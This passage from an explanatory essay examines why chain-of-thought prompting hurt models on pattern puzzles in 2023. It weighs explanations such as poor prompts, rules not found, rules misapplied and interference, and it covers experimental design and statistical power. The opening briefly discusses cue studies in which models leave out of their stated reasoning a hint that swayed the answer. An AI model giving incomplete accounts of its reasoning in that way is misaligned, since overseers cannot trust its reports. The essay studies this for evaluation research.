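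The case is incomplete because none of these studies measured both faithfulness and accuracy on the same puzzles. Young did not test the models that scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, and a model might omit a hint from its reasoning on a chemistry question but describe its work on a colored grid accurately. Faithfulness may also have improved along with accuracy. Young cites a study by Feng and colleagues in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning, although the study used only sycophancy hints. The unfaithful-reasoning explanation would predict that faithfulness and accuracy improve together, but the same training could have improved both without one causing the other.

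A defender of the 2023 claim could also reply that failing to mention a cue is different from reasoning badly. A model might reason well about a physics problem, find two options equally plausible, and let the user's opinion decide between them without saying so. On this view, the cue tests measure how fully a model reports its reasons, and are only weak evidence of whether it can reason through a puzzle.

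The distinction is correct, and Barez and colleagues draw the same one between completeness and soundness. But it defends the 2023 claim against the cue tests only by reading that claim as one about soundness, which does not explain why the reasoning was bad.

The cue tests do not rule out a weaker version of the explanation. Perhaps a model need not mention everything that influenced it, as long as its answer depends on the steps it writes. For example, a model might recognize a grid as similar to one from its training, guess that the rule is a mirror image, and then work out the reflection cell by cell. If it never mentions the resemblance, its chain is incomplete, but the cell-by-cell work still produces the answer. Training might have helped newer models partly by teaching them to write steps like these and rely on them.

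That could explain some of the progress since 2023, but it doesn't explain the original failures well. In the printed pointer-value transcript, GPT-4 appears to follow the rule it wrote, but the rule was wrong, so following it more closely would not have helped.

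## Which experiments would separate the explanations?

In one transcript, GPT-4 seems to have followed a false rule, but accuracy scores can't show how often this happened. A score on pattern puzzles combines at least three probabilities. Let *r* be the chance that the model finds the rule, *a* the chance that it applies the rule correctly once it has found it, and *g* the chance that it gives the right answer without finding the rule. It might do that by luck, or by continuing a pattern it cannot describe. Then

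accuracy = r·a + (1 − r)·g.

Two invented models can have the same accuracy for very different reasons:

| | r | a | g | Accuracy | Accuracy when given the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.45 + 0.03 = 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48 | 0.90 |

Putting the true rule in the prompt sets *r* to 1, so accuracy becomes *a*. Model A barely improves because its main problem was applying rules, while Model B's accuracy almost doubles.

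This assumes that a model applies every rule equally well, including the ones it would not have found. Rules that are hard to find may also be hard to apply. If Model B applied those rules correctly only 60% of the time, its accuracy with the true rule would be 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72.

Real models can differ in this way too. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), models had to work out the physics of artificial worlds and write code for it. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 passed about equally often. Each model had eight failed runs in which it had the right idea but wrote the wrong code, but Claude drew the wrong inference from the data in ten failed runs and GPT-5.5 in five. These counts come from reading the runs, so an experiment that changes what the model is given would be stronger evidence.

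### Giving the model the rule

Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, ran such an experiment on mathematical proofs. They separate discovery (finding a workable strategy) from execution (turning it into a valid proof). To measure execution, they gave the model a correct solution sketch of at most 25 words. The table shows how many of 105 attempts at 35 problems from 2026 competitions succeeded.

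| Model | No sketch | Sketch for another problem | Right sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 24 | 13 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41 | 38 | 81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83 | 77 | 104 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45 | 41 | 73 |

The sketches for other problems didn't help, so the gain came from the content of the right sketch, not just from the longer prompt. An experiment on pattern puzzles would need the same control, using rules from other puzzles.

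Claude still failed 32 times with the right sketch, so finding a strategy was not its only difficulty. Dividing its successes without a sketch by its successes with one gives a rough chance of discovery of 45/73, or 62%. The same calculation gives 80% for GPT-5.5. (Hasan and colleagues estimate discovery separately for each problem, which is more accurate.)

The division works for proofs because a model can almost never write a valid proof without a workable strategy, so *g* is close to zero. On pattern puzzles, the division would overestimate *r*. For Model B, it gives 0.48/0.90 = 0.53, but the true value is 0.4.

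Execution also depends on how much the model can write. When Hasan and colleagues raised the limit from 200,000 tokens to 1.6 million on a larger set of problems, Claude's successes with the right sketch rose from 113 to 153 out of 171. GPT-5.5, which had little room to improve, rose from 162 to 168. A low value of *a* may therefore mean only that the model reached its token limit, which is a real possibility for the 512-token chains of 2023.

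In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), reasoning models received an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, but still failed at about the same points as without it. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 4,095 for 12 disks, so a token limit could matter here as well. But a model that got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks failed before the 50th move with 12, so the number of moves it had written cannot fully explain the failures.

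Two variations would make the supplied-rule test more informative. *Beyond Instruction Following* (2024) gives the model the right rule either alone or among other rules, which separates choosing the wrong rule from misapplying the right one. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) measures how well a model performs a step when the information it needs is missing, correct or corrupted. If accuracy on a pattern puzzle falls sharply when the model is given a false rule, the model uses the rules it receives. If accuracy stays the same, the model probably ignores them.

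### What each explanation predicts

Six tests could help separate the explanations. The experimenter can supply the rule, or try many prompts, choose the best on one set of puzzles and score it on a different set. The other tests are to run the model's stated rule as code, check whether that rule is correct, change the chain of thought as Lanham and colleagues did, and raise the token limit.

| Test | Poor prompt | Rule not found | Rule misapplied | Answer not drawn from the chain | Writing interferes |
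|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try many prompts | Large gain | Little gain | Little gain | Little gain | Prompts that ask for less writing do best |
| Supply the true rule | Gain | Large gain | Little gain | Unclear | Written steps do less harm |
| Run the stated rule as code | Unclear | Little gain | Large gain | Score may rise or fall | Still worse than direct answers |
| Swap the chain or cut it short | Unclear | Answer follows the new chain | Answer follows it, with slips | Answer stays the same | Cutting the chain raises accuracy |
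| Score the stated rule | Better with a better prompt | Mostly wrong | Mostly right | Often disagrees with the answer | Wrong even on puzzles solved directly |
| Raise the token limit | Little gain | Gain if the model checks more rules | Gain if the rule takes many steps | Little gain | No gain, or a loss |

These predictions are for pure cases, and several explanations can be true at once.

No single test is enough, because every result in the table fits more than one explanation. Suppose the hidden rule is "replace every 0 with a 5" and the new list is [0, 3, 0, 0]. The model writes the right rule but answers [5, 3, 5, 0]. It may have misapplied that rule, or it may have followed a narrower one instead, such as "replace the first two zeros". *BDH-CQ* (2026) makes the same point about a model that returns grids without any reasoning, whose answers don't show whether it applied the correct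 rule incompletely or a narrower rule fully.

Running the written rule as code would give the correct answer, [5, 3, 5, 5], under either explanation. To tell the explanations apart, the experimenter can change the 5 in the written rule to a 7. If the model's answer becomes [7, 3, 7, 0], it used its chain but made a mistake in applying the rule. If the answer stays [5, 3, 5, 0], it did not come from the chain.

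Scoring the stated rule has a different weakness, because a model may use a rule without being able to state it. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024), the way models sorted texts closely matched simple rules, but the models of the time could state only a small fraction of those rules. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, the correlation between stating the rules well and playing efficiently was 0.85 for people and 0.54 for models. Some models may have succeeded by recalling similar examples.

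Asking for the rule can also change the result. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, asking for it lowered a model's accuracy from 98.7% to 93.4% in one experiment and from 73.7% to 68.7% in another with a different kind of rule. The model's answers agreed with its stated rule about 96% of the time in both. We would expect these drops if writing the rule interferes with answering, so the experimenter should also run every puzzle without asking for a rule.

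Wrong answers provide some evidence of the rule a solver used, even if the solver is never asked to state it. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) looks for programs that reproduce the mistakes people and models make. These programs tend to be shorter than the true rule, which is consistent with the solver having settled for a rule that fit enough of the examples. The method accounts for only about half of the non-trivial errors, and it identifies a rule the solver may have used without showing how the solver arrived at it.

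### How much of this has already been done?

Zheng and colleagues ran versions of most of these tests in one study. Their results favor a combination of two explanations, that the model fails to find the rules and that writing out its reasoning interferes with its answers.

They also varied the number of examples from 3 to 15 on the list functions and COGS, and direct prompting's lead over chain of thought grew as that number rose. This counts against the idea that chain of thought failed only because there were too few examples to identify the rule. It fits interference better, because extra examples may help a model continue a pattern more than they help it describe one.

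The study used only one prompt for each method, so it doesn't show how much a better chain-of-thought prompt would have helped. It also compared rules stated in one run with answers given in another, under a different prompt, so a model may have stated a wrong rule but used a better one when answering. Asking for the rule and the answer in the same run would fix this, although it could lower accuracy.

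### Competence and performance

Philosophers and cognitive scientists face a similar problem when they ask whether a failed test shows that an ability is missing. Following the linguist Noam Chomsky, they distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, how someone does on a particular occasion. A student who knows the material but panics in the exam has the competence and performs badly.

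Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet the standard for a task under ideal conditions, and describe three ways a competent model can fail:

- The test may require an extra skill. A model may prefer "every child has studied" to "every child have studied", as shown by the probabilities it gives the two sentences, but do worse when asked which one is better English.
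- The model may not have enough computation. Some models fail with a short chain of thought and succeed with a longer one.
- Another process inside the model may interfere. A small network can learn a general method for addition while memorized answers still get in its way.

The first corresponds roughly to the prompt-design explanation, the second to the token limit, and the third to interference. One of their examples also resembles the puzzles of 2023. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse on letter analogies when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do poorly without running code.

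According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), we can infer that a model lacks an ability only if no equally good explanation of its failure is compatible with the model having that ability. This is a reasonable standard, and the 2023 inference doesn't meet it, because a misunderstanding of the task would explain the scores about as well as a failure to reason. But the possibility that some untried prompt might have worked isn't an equally good explanation, because it would fit any failure.

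*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests looking for a model's competence in the probabilities it gives to pieces of text, and treating its response to a prompt as performance. This suits grammar but is less helpful for puzzles that need several steps of work before the answer. Hua and colleagues compared scoring methods and found that probabilities can be misleading too.

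### Where does the prompt end and the ability begin?

A prompt that states the true rule is also a better prompt. If Model B's accuracy rises from 0.48 to 0.90, one researcher can say that the original prompt was poor, and another can say that the model couldn't find the rule. Before they see the results, they need to agree on what counts as a prompt improvement.

A workable limit is to allow only information that is the same for every puzzle, such as the answer format, an instruction to check each possible rule against all the examples, or worked solutions to other puzzles. If accuracy rises under this limit, the original prompt was the problem. If it rises only when the prompt contains the true rule, the model had trouble finding the rule.

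A prompt that lists all 250 list functions would still meet the limit, because it is the same for every puzzle. To prevent this, the people writing the prompts should work with one set of rules, and the experimenter should test the prompts on puzzles with other rules. Pointer-value retrieval can't be used for this test, because a single rule covers every puzzle and a general prompt could state it.

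*Beyond Elicitation* (2025) similarly distinguishes prompts that bring out what a model already knows from prompts that provide new knowledge. Advice about strategy, such as "Look for a number that tells you where to look," falls somewhere in between because it might teach the model something or just remind it of something it knows. Under the limit proposed here, such advice counts as part of the prompt if it helps with rules its writer had not seen.

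The researchers also have to choose between measuring accuracy with the best prompt and averaging it over many prompts. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability by average performance over many prompts, and requires it to survive small changes in wording. Suppose one prompt in 100 gives 90% accuracy and the others give 10%. The average is 10.8%, so by this definition the model would probably lack the capability. The prompt-design explanation requires only that a suitable prompt exists, so the best prompt is the right test, provided it still works on new puzzles.

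That condition matters because the best of many scores is partly luck. If 20 prompts each have a true accuracy of 50%, the highest score on a test of 250 puzzles will average about 56%, assuming the scores vary independently.

The search should be repeated for each model, since a prompt that works well for GPT-4o may not suit GPT-5, according to *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025). Even a thorough search may find little improvement. In *Knowing How to Edit* (2025), the gap between a small Llama model and GPT-4o was much larger than the gain from any method of improving prompts.

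### How many puzzles would the experiment need?

Small differences between prompts are hard to detect. Suppose that accuracy is near 50% and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. If the two prompts are tested on separate groups of puzzles, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/δ²

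puzzles. Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and δ is the difference between them. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With accuracies near 0.5, the part in square brackets is about 0.5, so n ≈ 7.85 × 0.5/0.05² ≈ 1,570.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both conditions the same questions and analyzing the difference on each one. This pairing cancels much of the noise. If one prompt succeeds and the other fails on 20% of the puzzles, the part in brackets becomes 0.20 − 0.05² = 0.1975, and about 620 puzzles are enough.

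The 2023 study had 250 list-function puzzles. With a separate group of that size for each prompt, a researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 12.5 points. Testing both prompts on the same puzzles would reduce the detectable difference to about 8 points if their results differed on 20% of the puzzles. GPT-4's loss of 3.8 points was well below either figure.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test for paired right-or-wrong answers. The test uses only the puzzles that the model solves with one prompt but not the other. If the model solves 78 of 620 puzzles only with the new prompt and 46 only with the old one, the test statistic is (78 − 46)/√(78 + 46) ≈ 2.9. That is above 1.96, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

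Collecting several answers to each question also makes smaller differences detectable. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. He advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this can change the model's behavior and make scores vary more between questions.

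Running six tests on several models also creates many chances for a false positive, so the researchers need to correct for the number of comparisons. When *evalci* (2026) made this correction for a public ranking of models, a third of the gaps between neighboring models were not statistically significant.

Adding more questions about the same rules provides less information than the number of questions suggests. A researcher could turn 250 list functions into 2,000 questions by testing each rule on eight new lists, but a model will probably get most of a rule's eight questions right if it finds the rule and most of them wrong if it doesn't. If it always got all eight right or all eight wrong, the 2,000 questions would provide no more information than 250. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. Different wordings of one question are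 also related, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats all versions of a question as a single unit when estimating uncertainty. For pattern puzzles, the safest plan is to use at least 620 different rules.
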